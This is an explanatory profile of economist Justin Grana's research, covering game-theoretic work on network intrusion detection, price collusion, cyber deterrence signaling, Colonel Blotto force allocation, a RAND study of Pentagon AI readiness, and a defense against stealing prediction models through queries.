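# Justin Grana: economist and game theorist working on AI and security

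## Economics training and work with David Wolpert, to 2017

Justin Grana is an economist who applies game theory and statistics to computer security, military competition and artificial intelligence. Grana earned a doctorate at American University in Washington, then worked at the Santa Fe Institute (a complex-systems research center in New Mexico), the RAND Corporation (a policy research organization) and Microsoft.

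Grana's curriculum vitae of July 2019 lists bachelor's degrees in economics and Spanish from Xavier University in Cincinnati in 2010 and a doctorate in economics from American University in 2016. Alan Isaac chaired the dissertation committee, and the other two advisers were Nathan Larson and David Wolpert, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute. Grana held a postdoctoral post at the institute from 2015 to 2017 and moved to RAND in 2018.

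Wolpert co-wrote all six of the journal articles, conference papers and working papers on the 2019 list. James Bono, then an economist at the consultancy Economists Incorporated, co-wrote four of them and wrote with Grana again during Grana's years at Microsoft. Grana, Wolpert and Bono were already writing together in 2014, on auctions of airport slots. In 2015 they worked with two others on what an unmanned aircraft should do after losing its radio link.

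### Games and the dissertation

In economics, a game is a model of several decision makers in which each one's result depends on what the others do. Suppose a thief can raid server A or server B, and a guard can watch only one of them. If the guard picks the right server, the guard gains 1 and the thief loses 1; otherwise the guard loses 1 and the thief gains 1. No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the guard always watches A, the thief raids B, and then the guard wants to watch B. The only stable arrangement is for each to choose at random with equal odds, because then neither can do better by changing alone. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone, and a mixed-strategy equilibrium is one that involves deliberate randomizing.

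Grana's dissertation, *Behavior-Based Cyber Security* (2016), was about thieves and guards of this kind inside computer networks. The first part uses knowledge of an attacker's behavior to improve detection. In the second, the defender has to sort noisy signals into attack and no attack, so the model doesn't need players who deliberately choose at random. The third combines these approaches for the "level-k" players of behavioral game theory, who have limited foresight and assume that others reason one step less far than they do. The main result is that a defender who specifies exactly when and where the attack will come leaves the other machines open, and does better to assume that the attacker will exploit every weakness.

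### A detector with a model of the attacker

Grana published the statistical part of this work in a 2016 journal article with five co-authors, including Wolpert. *A Likelihood Ratio Detector for Identifying Within-Perimeter Computer Network Attacks* considers an attacker who is already inside a network. Someone has opened a malicious attachment, and the attacker now controls one machine of little value. The valuable data are elsewhere, so the attacker must move from machine to machine collecting credentials. Attackers change their methods quickly, but this movement slightly raises traffic along their path whatever method they use.

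The usual tool for finding such a trail was the anomaly detector, a program that raises an alarm when network activity departs from a statistical model of normal activity. But plenty of harmless activity is unusual too. The Santa Fe Institute's *How to detect hackers who know we're on to them* (2016) gives the example of new employees finding their way around the network, and quotes Grana complaining of "a ton of false alarms."

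In the model of normal traffic, machines are points joined by one-way links, and each link carries messages at random moments with a known average rate λ. The messages follow a Poisson process, so the chance of a message in the next instant is always the same, whatever has happened before. The probability of seeing k messages on a link over a window of length T is e^(−λT)(λT)^k / k!. The links are independent, so multiplying these probabilities over all of them gives the probability of the whole record if there is no attack. A simple anomaly detector uses only this probability and raises the alarm when it is too small.

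Grana and Wolpert's team added a model of the intruder. In it, the attacker controls one machine at time zero. A compromised machine keeps sending its ordinary messages and adds malicious ones at a low rate Δ, which raises its traffic rate on a link from λ to λ + Δ. The first malicious message to reach a clean machine compromises it, and compromised machines never recover.

In the first experiment, each link carries one message per unit of time on average, the attacker adds 3 percent, and the window is 1,500 units long. A link out of a machine that the attacker held from the start will carry about 1,545 messages instead of 1,500, but chance alone typically moves the count by about 39 in either direction. An excess that small on one link is almost no evidence of an attack, but several in an order that an intruder could have followed are much stronger evidence.

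The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed data if an attack is under way, divided by its probability if none is. The detector raises an alarm when the ratio passes a threshold. If the attacker behaves as the model assumes, then by a standard result in statistics no other test will catch more attacks for the same rate of false alarms.

The denominator is the easy product above. The numerator would be easy too if the defender knew when each machine was compromised. One could then count the messages on each link before and after that moment, and apply the rate λ to the first group and λ + Δ to the second. But the defender doesn't know these times, and the same traffic could have come from an attacker who took machine B early and machine C late, or C first, or only B. So the calculation has to cover every possible history of the attack, weighting each by how likely the attacker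 was to produce it. It sums over the orders in which machines can be compromised and integrates over the times at which this happens.

The authors approximated it by Monte Carlo sampling, that is, by generating histories at random:

1. Start with the first machine compromised at time zero.
2. Add up the malicious rates on all links that lead from compromised machines to clean ones, and draw a random waiting time from the exponential distribution with that total rate.
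3. If the waiting time runs past the end of the window, the history is complete. If not, pick the next victim, giving each clean machine a chance equal to its share of the total rate, and go back to step 2.
4. Compute the probability of the observed traffic under the finished history.

The average of step 4 over many histories approaches the numerator. It needs no extra weighting because the sampling already produces likely histories more often than unlikely ones.

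For most experiments, the authors simulated 400 windows of traffic, half of them with an intruder. They then drew receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves, which plot the share of attacks a detector catches against the share of clean windows in which it raises a false alarm, as the threshold changes. They tried four attackers: one who is slow throughout, one who enters slowly and then speeds up, one who rushes through at half the normal traffic rate, and one who grows more aggressive near the target. Against all four, the likelihood ratio detector did at least as well as the simple anomaly detector at every false alarm rate. Low false alarm rates matter most in practice, because a security team can investigate only a few alarms. Seven of the nine groups of results in the paper's summary show a clear advantage for the likelihood ratio detector at false alarm rates below 5 percent.

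Because real attackers may not follow the model, Grana and his coauthors also tested the detector with wrong assumptions. Random errors of 10, 20 and 30 percent in the assumed attack rates made almost no difference. When the detector allowed for every path and the attacker took only one, the gain was modest at low false alarm rates and largest at a rate of about one half, which is too high to be useful in practice. They also ran tests using network layouts and message rates from login records at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Both detectors did worse there, partly because the intruder could reach few machines (three of 21 in one case), but their ranking did not change.

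I would give the Los Alamos test less weight than the phrase "real-world networks" suggests. The records contained no attacks. The authors simulated the background traffic from estimated rates and added a simulated intruder at 10 percent of the background rate, so the detector was again tested on an attacker that matched its own model. The comparison is also weak because the simple anomaly detector treats unusually quiet traffic as suspicious. The authors acknowledge that testing only for increases would fix this. An existing detector, PathScan, did that, but they did not run it. The experiments do show that a rough model of the attacker is useful, but the claim to beat "state-of-the-art techniques" goes beyond what they tested.

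### From a fixed attacker to a strategic one

That paper does not model a game. Its attacker sends messages at fixed random rates and does not respond to anything, although the institute's announcement describes attackers who follow near-optimal strategies because they know that defenders are looking.

Grana described the missing step in an interview for Complexity Explorer's *Game Theory II* (2017). An attacker inside a network wants to send stolen data out to the internet while a defender watches the outgoing traffic. Sending everything at once would reveal the attacker, so the best strategy is to send the data slowly, which Grana concedes is "not terribly surprising." The result is useful because each side's equilibrium strategy is the best reply to the other's, so working out how slowly a clever attacker would send the data also identifies the best detector against that attacker. The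 defender can then look for that slow leak and ignore other oddities, which reduces false alarms. Someone has to supply the attacker's rates by hand for the likelihood ratio detector, but here solving the game would provide them. However, according to the 2016 paper, solving for a goal-driven attacker can become intractable with only a few machines.

### Collusion when news arrives at random times

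Grana's economics work also used random timing. The Army and NASA grants on the 2019 list both have "event-driven game theory" in their titles. In these games, players act when something happens rather than at fixed turns. The fullest result is a paper on price collusion. The curriculum vitae still listed it as a working paper, and it went online in the same month with the same three authors.

ScienceBlog's *How random tweaks in timing can lead to new game theory strategies* introduces the subject with two gas stations facing each other at a lonely highway exit. A simplified calculation, which is not the paper's model, shows when the owners do at least as well by sharing the market as by undercutting each other. Let P be the yearly profit from the whole market at the high price, and let r be the rate at which the owners discount future money. If they share the market forever, each earns P/2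 a year, which is worth P/(2r) today. An owner who undercuts slightly takes all of P until the rival notices and starts a price war that wipes out profits. If the rival reacts at random at rate m, so after 1/m years on average, undercutting is worth P/(r + m). Sharing is at least as good when P/(2r) ≥ P/(r + m), which simplifies to m ≥ r. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, sharing is at least as good even if the rival takes ten years on average to react, and at a lower discount rate the rival can be slower still.

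In *Reasoning About ‘When’ Instead of ‘What’* (2019), Grana, Bono and Wolpert added changing demand and private knowledge. The most that customers will pay jumps between a low and a high level at random times, at rate γ. Each firm separately learns the current level at random times, at rates λ₁ and λ₂, and can tell the other firm, truthfully or not. A public signal reveals both firms' prices at rate μ. The signals show only the present, so a firm can cheat without being caught if it returns to the agreed price before the next public signal.

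Collusion can still survive. Each firm reports demand truthfully, charges the most that customers will pay, and permanently drops its price to zero once a signal shows that the two firms' prices differ. This strategy is an equilibrium if the firms are patient enough and the ratio of the high demand level to the low one lies between 1 + γ/(γ + λ₁ + λ₂) and 2 + (λ₁ + λ₂)/γ. Below the lower limit, a firm that learns demand is high prefers to report low demand, because the low price sells in either state and the high price sells nothing once demand falls. Above the upper limit, a firm that learns demand is low prefers to keep the price high and wait for demand to rise.

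When the high demand level is twice the low one, collusion fails below a minimum rate of price revelation μ. This minimum rises with the discount rate and falls to zero as the firms become perfectly patient, much as in the gas station calculation. Only the firms' total learning rate, λ₁ + λ₂, matters, because colluding firms share what they learn. A well-informed firm and a nearly uninformed one can therefore collude as easily as two equally informed ones. In an extension, firms also keep to the agreed price because a lower one might convince the rival that demand has dropped, and the rival would then cut its own price.

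These are theorems about a stylized market, and ScienceBlog's account notes that it was too early to compare them with real data.

### Paying to change the rules

In early 2017 Grana described a project on the difference between lobbying and bribing (Complexity Explorer, 2017). It grew into *How Much Would You Pay to Change a Game before Playing It?* (Wolpert and Grana, 2019), which considers a player who may pay to change the rules before play begins. The payment resembles lobbying if the other players see whether it was made, and a bribe if they know only that the player had the chance to make it. The 2019 curriculum vitae lists D. Foley as a third author, but the published version names only Wolpert and Grana.

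The paper splits the value of a small rule change into three parts: the direct effect on the payer's results, the effect of the payer changing strategy, and the effect of the other players changing theirs. The second part is zero for a fully rational player, because someone already playing the best strategy gains nothing from a small adjustment. The third counts only when the other players can see the payment.

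Their fishing example shows how much the outcome can depend on whether a rival sees a payment. Two players overfish the same water, and one of them can pay to raise the patrol boat's fuel budget, which makes the boat more likely to catch violators. If the rival sees the payment, both fish less and both gain, so the player will pay as long as the initial chance of being caught is below about one third. If the rival cannot see it, the player is tempted to keep the money and go on overfishing while the rival holds back. The rival knows this, so cooperation fails. The player would then have to receive money to accept a change that would leave both better off.

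The framework also covers players who make mistakes. In the guard and thief example, the guard might earn less for catching the thief at server A than at server B. A higher reward at A is good for the guard in itself, but it also draws an error-prone guard toward A when B is still the better server to watch. A guard who foresees this will pay less for the increase. Grana said in the institute's news item, *How much would you pay to change a game before playing it?* (2019), that players "will consider how difficult their future decisions will be."

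### Event-driven learning and the online courses

Grana's only paper about machine learning in this period was *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Event-Driven Multi-Agent Decision Processes* (2017), on which he was the third of seven authors. His curriculum vitae dates the journal version to 2018. Menda, Chen and colleagues trained neural networks to control teams whose members act at different times. Each member picks an extended action, such as flying to a particular fire, and chooses again only when some event ends it. The researchers adapted an existing training algorithm to discount rewards by the time an action takes instead of by the number of steps.

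In a simulation of six buses on a ten-stop loop, the trained policy spaced the buses evenly after about 100 minutes, compared with about 200 for a tuned rule of thumb. A second simulation, of three aircraft fighting nine fires, shows how fixed time steps can mislead. Putting out a fire took three seconds, and an aircraft's attempt lasted about three seconds, so around half the attempts fell just short. A simulator with coarse time steps counted every attempt as a success, and policies trained on it did markedly worse once the timing was exact. The authors say they built this case to expose the problem, but they also found that fixing it by shrinking the time step takes much more computation. To keep the chance of two events falling in one step constant, the step must shrink roughly with the 2.2 power of the number of agents.

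The two courses came out in 2017 on Complexity Explorer, the Santa Fe Institute's teaching site, and require little beyond basic algebra. *Game Theory I* covers static games, in which everyone moves once, up to the Nash equilibrium. *Game Theory II* covers games that unfold over time. Some Nash equilibria in these games rest on threats that nobody would carry out, and the course teaches students to discard those equilibria. It also covers players who cannot see everything and players who do not always choose well. Grana called the one-shot game "just a way to get one’s feet wet" and preferred the material in the second course.

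## Game theory for defense problems at RAND, from 2018

Grana worked at RAND as an associate economist in the Washington area. Grana's curriculum vitae also lists a core faculty post teaching game theory at the Pardee RAND Graduate School. By November 2019 Grana was working on cyber deterrence, US Army contracting data, how to divide military forces among several fights, and how to protect machine learning models from theft. A RAND study of artificial intelligence in the Pentagon dates from the same period.

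### Threats that nobody can verify

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. It works only if the attacker believes the defender can retaliate and the defender can identify the attacker. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) argue in *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* that neither condition holds well in computer networks. Cyber weapons often exploit software flaws that the victim has not noticed, so demonstrating a weapon makes it useless. Attribution, or working out who carried out a cyberattack, is difficult because attackers can hide their identity.

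Jonathan Welburn and Karen Schwindt were Grana's colleagues at RAND. The three asked whether a defender could still benefit from signaling, that is, from sending a message about its own strength in order to change what the attacker does. In their game such messages cost nothing and the attacker cannot check them. Play runs as follows:

1. Chance makes the defender strong with probability γ and weak otherwise. The defender learns which, but the attacker knows only γ.
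2. The defender claims to be strong or weak, truthfully or not.
3. The attacker hears the claim and decides whether to attack.
4. An alarm reaches the defender with probability π₁ if there was an attack and with the lower probability π₂ if there was none.
5. The defender decides whether to retaliate, and may do so without an alarm or ignore one.

| | Defender retaliates | Defender does nothing |
|---|---|---|
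| Attack | attacker 1 − c, defender r − 1 | attacker 1, defender −1 |
| No attack | attacker −v, defender −w | both 0 |

Retaliation by a strong defender hurts the attacker more (a higher c) and benefits the defender more (a higher r). The benefit could come from stopping an attack in progress, satisfying political pressure or building a reputation. Because r is always less than 1, the defender would rather not be attacked at all.

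Complete peace is impossible in this game. If the attacker never attacked, every alarm would be false, so the defender would never retaliate and attacking would be safe. Complete honesty is also impossible, because if the attacker believed every claim, either the strong or the weak defender would gain by lying. There are always "babbling" equilibria, in which the claims carry no information and the attacker ignores them.

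The authors also found an equilibrium in which a strong defender always claims to be strong, while a weak one sometimes bluffs and sometimes admits weakness. A defender that claimed strength retaliates whether or not there is an alarm, but one that admitted weakness retaliates only after an alarm, and not every time.

In the paper's first example, these signals reduce the probability of an attack from 77.2 percent in a babbling equilibrium to 71.5 percent in the partly honest one. The reduction comes from the admissions of weakness. A defender who has claimed strength will retaliate anyway, so the attacker gains nothing by holding back and attacks 87 percent of the time. The attack rate drops to 41 percent when the defender has admitted weakness, because that defender waits for evidence before retaliating and the attacker can gain by holding back.

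### When the defender gains from more attacks

In the second example, the defender does better by luring the attacker into attacking more. The defender is strong with probability 0.32. An alarm sounds after 95 percent of attacks, and half the time when there has been no attack. Retaliation lowers a guilty attacker's payoff by 5 if the defender is strong and by 3 if it is weak, and lowers an innocent attacker's payoff by 3. Correct retaliation raises the defender's payoff by 0.9 if it is strong and by 0.7 if it is weak, while wrongful retaliation lowers it by 0.6.

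In the babbling equilibrium used for comparison, a weak defender never retaliates and a strong one is indifferent about retaliating after an alarm. If β is the probability of attack, a strong defender's expected gain from answering a true alarm, 0.95 × β × 0.9, must equal its expected loss from answering a false one, 0.5 × (1 − β) × 0.6, so β = 0.26.

In the partly honest equilibrium, a weak defender bluffs 47 percent of the time, so exactly half of all claims of strength are true. An attacker who hears such a claim expects retaliation in any case. Holding back yields −3. Attacking yields 1 − 5 = −4 against a strong defender and 1 − 3 = −2 against a weak one, so it also yields −3 on average. The attacker is therefore willing to randomize, and attacks 96 percent of the time after a claim of strength and 31 percent after an admission of weakness. The table gives the overall results. Its figures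 by type and for retaliation are calculated from the paper's formulas.

| | Babbling | Partly honest |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of attack | 0.260 | 0.729 |
| Strong defender's payoff | −0.260 | −0.118 |
| Weak defender's payoff | −0.260 | −0.311 |
| Defender's average payoff | −0.260 | −0.249 |
| Probability of retaliation | 0.190 | 0.811 |
| Probability of wrongful retaliation | 0.114 | 0.115 |

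The authors give two reasons for the gain. First, retaliation is less likely to be a mistake when attacks are common. In this example, the defender retaliates four times as often with almost no increase in wrongful retaliation. Second, the extra attacks fall more heavily on the strong defender, who benefits most from retaliating.

Both reasons depend on the payoffs. A defender that retaliates against an attack loses only 0.1 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, but it loses 0.6 if it retaliates wrongfully. A defender that is going to retaliate anyway would therefore rather be attacked. These payoffs are a strong assumption for many cyberattacks, because retaliating does not recover stolen data.

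The benefit of signaling also depends on which babbling equilibrium it is compared with, and the authors set aside which one the players would reach. With the first example's numbers, the paper's formulas allow another babbling equilibrium in which the attack probability is only 41 percent, and signaling increases attacks compared with that one. Whenever the partly honest equilibrium exists, there is also a babbling equilibrium in which the attacker always attacks and the defender always retaliates. The defender prefers this equilibrium to signaling. In the second example, the defender's average payoff is −0.236 there and −0.249 with signaling. The model shows that unverifiable claims can change an attacker's behavior, but it is weak support for a policy of making them.

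The work appeared as *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* in the *European Journal of Operational Research*, online in 2022 and in print in 2023. The Stimson Center (2025), a policy research group in Washington, recommended that states improve their signaling as part of cyber deterrence. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) studies costly signals, an extension that the 2019 paper proposed. In one case, only a strong defender sends a costly signal. This works only if the defender can commit to it in advance, because a weak defender would gain by sending the signal too.

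### Several suspects

Welburn, Grana and Schwindt built their game on an earlier draft of Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, whose model has no signaling but allows any number of possible attackers. With more than one suspect, a defender can miss an attack, react to a false alarm, or blame the wrong attacker. The RAND game has only one possible attacker, so the defender can make only the first two mistakes.

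Suppose only A and B could have carried out an attack, they attack equally often, and their attacks leave identical traces. After an attack, each is guilty with probability one half. If A triples its attack rate, the probability that B is guilty drops to one quarter. The defender retaliates against a suspect only if the benefit outweighs the risk of punishing an innocent party. B now faces less retaliation and attacks more, so one aggressive attacker encourages all the others. Baliga and colleagues point to the cyberattack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence routed it through North Korean internet addresses, and North Korea was already a prime suspect because of earlier attacks.

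A defender therefore can't treat deterring each attacker as a separate problem. Concentrating on China and Russia encourages others to attack, which makes Chinese and Russian attacks harder to attribute. Reducing false alarms helps, but better attribution can weaken deterrence when it means detecting more attacks whose perpetrators are hard to identify. If the defender can commit to a policy in advance, it should be toughest on the attackers who are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive.

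Unlike the RAND model, the one by Baliga and colleagues has exactly one equilibrium, as they prove, so it avoids the problem of choosing which equilibria to compare. In most of their results, the defender is worse off when attacks increase, and nothing like the luring result appears. But their defender cannot communicate, and they assume it would want to retaliate if it knew who was responsible. Neither game covers escalation over several rounds. In a one-page summary, *Insight on the Strategy of Cyber Deterrence Through Game Theory*, the RAND authors list other complications, including retaliation by physical force and the loss of a cyber weapon after it is used.

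### Colonel Blotto and the size of a unit

Grana's other defense game at RAND concerned how to spread forces over several battlefields. The mathematician Émile Borel introduced the problem in 1921. Shubik and Weber describe his first example, in which two sides with equal forces fight over three points. RAND had studied the problem since at least 1950. In *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game*, Gross and Wagner (1950) had Colonel Blotto and an enemy fight over hills of different values.

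Suppose each side has six units to divide among three battlefields without seeing the other's plan, and the larger force wins each battlefield. An even split of 2, 2, 2 loses two battlefields to 3, 3, 0. That plan loses two to 4, 1, 1, which in turn loses two to 2, 2, 2. Like the guard and the thief, each side therefore has to randomize. *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (2024) shows, for a closely related game, that a plan can be part of an equilibrium if it gives no battlefield more than twice its fair share, which would be four units here.

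Now suppose one side's six units come in two blocks of three. Its best choice is to put the blocks on two battlefields picked at random. The other side can send 4, 1 and 1 units, also in random order, and win an average of five thirds of a battlefield to the block army's four thirds. Both armies have the same total strength, but the one with smaller units has more plans to choose from.

Fractionation is the degree to which a player can divide its resources into small units. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was interested in fractionation because of an idea it called Mosaic Warfare. Predd, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Acquiring a Mosaic Force*, describe this as a shift from large, slowly developed platforms to many simpler ones that commanders can combine as needed. DARPA's Strategic Technology Office sponsored *The Benefits of Fractionation in Competitive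 Resource Allocation* (2020), a RAND working paper by Jonathan Lamb, Grana and Nicholas O'Donoughue, which they published in *Computational Economics* in 2021. *Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game* (2021), with Grana as first author, is a longer RAND report on the subject.

The authors solved their games numerically with a new algorithm. Listing every plan soon becomes impractical, since there are about 12.6 billion ways to spread 50 units over ten battlefields. Fast algorithms for Blotto games go through the battlefields one at a time and track only how many units are left.

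With one type of resource, fractionation generally helps most when forces are small and the opponent's units are large, as in the example above. The advantage shrinks as forces grow, because an army with twenty blocks of three can come close to almost any split it wants.

The authors then let units fail at random. This mainly makes a force smaller on average, however finely it is divided. If every unit in the example fails with probability 20 percent, both armies lose an average of 1.2 of their six points of strength. But the block army loses everything 4 percent of the time, while the army of single units does so less than once in 10,000 battles. Lamb, Grana and O'Donoughue found that fractionation makes a force more robust to failure only when resources are scarce.

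When there are several types of resource, such as sensors and missiles, and battlefields respond differently to them, the advantage of fractionation no longer fades as forces grow. A likely reason is that a side whose platforms all carry the same bundle cannot send only sensors to one place and only missiles to another, however many platforms it buys. According to a note in the paper, "fractionated" here means fewer capabilities per platform, whereas earlier it meant fewer resources per platform. The result therefore supports specialized platforms, which need not be small.

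These findings come from comparing ways to divide a force in a simplified game. The RAND report recommends adding more realistic rules for who wins a battlefield and distinguishing reusable sensors from single-use missiles.

### Army contracts

By late 2019 Grana was studying empirically how the distribution of contractors affected the Army's costs and efficiency. The published report, Marcellino, Grana and colleagues' *Army Analytic Capabilities* (2021), addresses a different question. Grana was the second of six authors, and US Army Materiel Command sponsored the project.

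Army Contracting Command awarded almost 170,000 contracts worth $56.4 billion in fiscal year 2016, but it stored most of the documents as images that its analysts could not search. The RAND team extracted about 500,000 contracts from nine years of records, converted the images to text and built a search tool with free software.

They also trained a model to predict which contracts would end with unspent money that the Army could no longer use. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and it used data from 300,000 contracts. It was right about 88 percent of the time, compared with about 75 percent for always predicting that no money would be left over. It found 82 percent of the contracts with leftover funds, and 68 percent of the contracts it flagged had them. Marcellino and colleagues estimated that reallocating the money could be worth about $1 billion,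 but they do not show how much of it officials could have moved in time.

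## The Pentagon AI study and protecting models from theft, 2019 to 2020

Two of Grana's works from 2019 and 2020 deal directly with artificial intelligence. One is a RAND report, with 24 named authors, on whether the Pentagon was ready to use AI widely. The other is a short mathematical paper that Grana wrote alone, on how to stop customers of a prediction service from working out the model behind it.

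### Was the Pentagon ready for AI?

The Pentagon set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in 2018 to coordinate military AI. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 required the department's senior AI official to study AI and the department's competitiveness in it. In December 2018 the JAIC's director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, asked RAND for an independent assessment. The result was *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues. Grana is the sixth author. The team counted game theory among its areas of expertise, but the report's conclusions are the work of the whole team.

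The congressional staff who drafted the law told RAND that they already had plenty of reports on what the military might do with AI. They also did not want a comparison with China or Russia. They wanted to know whether the department was in a position to build and buy the technology. RAND broke this question into six dimensions:

- **Organization:** strategy, money, and who has authority over what.
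- **Advancement:** research, prototypes and testing.
- **Adoption:** buying systems, maintaining them, and changing procedures to make use of them.
- **Innovation:** the department's own culture and its ways of bringing in outside ideas.
- **Data:** the data themselves, the rules for using them, and the computers that store and process them.
- **Talent:** recruiting, developing and keeping skilled people.

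The team held 68 interviews in the federal government, 59 of them in the Defense Department, and 34 more in companies and universities. It also wrote six historical case studies, on subjects such as drones and the military's earlier experience with AI, and reviewed the department's AI spending in an annex that is not public. The interviews did not cover the intelligence agencies or the national laboratories, and the industry sample depended partly on who agreed to talk. The team assumed that the department should use AI on a large scale, so the report is not evidence for that view.

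They judged the department's posture to be "significantly challenged across all dimensions." Data were often missing or hard to interpret. For example, an Army database might give the number of tanks at a base without making clear whether that meant working tanks, tanks assigned to one unit, or every tank on the site. The department had no clear way to identify its AI specialists, who were scattered across job categories. Nobody inside or outside the department could yet test AI systems well enough to guarantee their safety.

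How much this mattered depended on the use. The authors distinguished office applications, such as managing health records, from support for military missions, such as analyzing drone video, and from AI built into weapons. In a later summary, *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), they expected 2019 investments to lead to large-scale use within five years for office applications, in five to ten years for most mission support, and after more than ten years for most weapons.

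One reason for the longer waits was that developers had designed the algorithms for commercial customers. A commercial search tool is designed for precision, meaning most of what it returns is relevant. An analyst looking for missile launchers in satellite images would rather have high recall, meaning the tool misses as few launchers as possible, even if it raises more false alarms.

### An office without the powers for its job

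The most pointed criticism was of the JAIC, which was meant to spread AI throughout the department and coordinate all AI projects costing more than $15 million a year. But it could not direct other offices' spending or stop a project that went against the strategy. It could list projects, though Tarraf and colleagues did not see how that would help spread AI. The list was also a problem because the department had no agreed rule for what counted as an AI project.

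The JAIC also had no five-year plan, and the team could not determine whether the center could submit its own budget requests. Most of its first staff were officers on loan for six months, and at the time of the interviews it expected to lose 70 percent of its personnel.

The report makes 11 recommendations. The main one is to match the JAIC's powers to its task, with two options for doing so. The department could give the JAIC authority over AI budgets and staff in the military services, which would probably need help from Congress. Or each service could have its own central AI organization, with the JAIC's director chairing a council of their representatives. Either way, the director would present to the deputy secretary's management forum at least once a year.

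The authors also wanted the JAIC to write a five-year plan with measurable goals, starting with office applications, and to review all the department's AI investments every year or two. Every AI project would have a budget for testing. To attract specialists, the department would release some of its data to outside researchers and make it easier for people to move between military, civilian and private jobs.

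The argument for centralizing rests largely on interviews with companies. The authors concede that the Pentagon is more like a conglomerate than a single company, because the services have long run much of their own business. RAND worked independently, but the study recommended strengthening the JAIC, which had commissioned it and had an interest in the answer.

In December 2021, the deputy defense secretary ordered the creation of the JAIC's successor, the office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The JAIC had been under the department's chief information officer, but the new office reported directly to the deputy secretary, as some of RAND's interviewees had wanted the JAIC to do.

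In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the office down a level, to report to the under secretary for research and engineering. In its announcement, CDAO (2025) promised that the move would speed up the use of AI. Shanahan, by then retired, thought it signaled to the force that AI "isn't a priority." The arrangement was still in place in May 2026, when Andrew Mapes, the office's acting principal deputy, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it was a chance to move faster.

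### Stealing a model by asking it questions

Companies that sell predictions often keep the model on their own servers. A mortgage lender might send such a company a customer's age, education and debts and get back the probability that the customer will default. Model stealing means learning the model's parameters, or copying its behavior, by sending it queries.

A thief may steal a model to avoid paying for each query or to keep sensitive data in-house. The parameters can also be valuable in themselves. For example, if a model predicts who will buy a product with and without seeing an advertisement, the thief can learn from its parameters how much the advertisement raises sales, and therefore how much one is worth.

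Grana proposed a defense in *Perturbing Inputs to Prevent Model Stealing*, a May 2020 conference paper that lists Microsoft and the Pardee RAND Graduate School as affiliations.

Suppose the service computes y = α + βx, with α = 2 and β = 3. A thief who knows the model is a straight line needs only two queries. An input of 0 returns 2 and an input of 1 returns 5, so the slope is 3.

The service could add random noise with an average of zero to its answers, but the thief could then ask the same two questions many times and average the replies. If the noise typically moves an answer by 1, the average of 10,000 answers is typically off by only 0.01. The service could instead give the same noisy answer whenever a question is repeated, but the thief could still cancel out the errors by trying many different inputs and fitting a line through the answers.

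### Distorting the inputs

Grana's method changes the input before it reaches the model. Adding zero-mean noise to x would achieve nothing here, because a linear model turns it into zero-mean noise in the answer. The change has to depend on x itself. Grana therefore replaces x with

g(x) = x + γ(x + λε),

where ε is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, γ sets the size of the distortion, and λ sets how random it is. The service then returns

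α + (1 + γ)βx + βγλε.

With a positive γ, this pushes positive inputs up and negative inputs down on average. If the inputs average zero, so do the changes. But the answers lie around a line with slope (1 + γ)β, so sending more queries only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong line. The error does not average out because it is correlated with the input, which economists call endogeneity.

Take γ = 0.2, λ = 1, and inputs with a mean of zero and a variance of 8.3. The thief's estimate of the slope converges to 1.2 × 3 = 3.6. The cost falls on honest customers, whose answers are less accurate. The mean squared difference between the distorted and undistorted answers is

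(βγ)²(Var(x) + λ²) = 0.36 × 9.3 ≈ 3.35.

An answer is therefore typically off by about 1.8, while the undistorted answers have a standard deviation of about 8.6. Doubling γ would double the thief's error and quadruple the mean squared error for customers.

Most of this cost comes from the stretching, and setting λ to zero would reduce it only to 2.99. Grana gives three reasons to keep the random part: it makes estimates from small samples less accurate, makes the distorted service harder to copy, and gives the thief a second unknown to reason about.

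But the defense fails if the thief learns λ. The answers scatter around the fitted line with a standard deviation of βγλ, which is 0.6 here. Dividing this by λ gives βγ, the amount by which the slope is too high, so the thief can recover the true slope: 3.6 − 0.6/1 = 3. (The paper's formal statement of this result leaves out the division by λ, but the proof includes it.)

The subtraction works only if the thief also knows that the service stretches its inputs rather than shrinking them. Otherwise, the thief could not rule out a true slope of 4.2 with γ = −1/7, which would produce the same line and the same scatter. Grana suggests also adding noise to the output, so that knowing λ is not enough.

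A thief who knew γ could correct the estimate even more easily. Grana expects that a defender would choose γ and λ at random, as the guard in the earlier example chooses a server, but leaves that game for future work. The defender would have to keep the same γ for many queries, because if the service drew a new γ every time, with an average of zero, the thief's estimate would converge to the true slope.

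### Reducing the cost to customers

The defense distorts predictions less with logistic regression, a standard way of predicting probabilities. Logistic regression computes α + βx as before, but treats the result as the logarithm of the odds and converts it into a probability along an S-shaped curve. The thief can convert the probabilities back, fit a line, and again arrive at 3.6. But the biggest changes to the input now tend to fall where the curve is almost flat, so they change the probability very little. The table uses the same α, β and γ and leaves out the random part.

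| Input x | True log odds | Distorted log odds | True probability | Distorted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −4.0 | −5.2 | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 62.2% | 55.0% |
| 2 | 8.0 | 9.2 | 99.97% | 99.99% |

In Grana's simulation, which uses the same α, β, λ and input variance, the error in the probabilities is negligible over a range of values of γ. These settings favor the method because the slope is so steep and the inputs so widely spread that most predictions are already close to 0 or 1. A service whose customers mostly ask about uncertain cases, like the one in the middle row, would lose more accuracy. Grana notes that the result also depends on the form of the distortion, and that a distortion concentrated on the steep part of the curve would cause larger errors.

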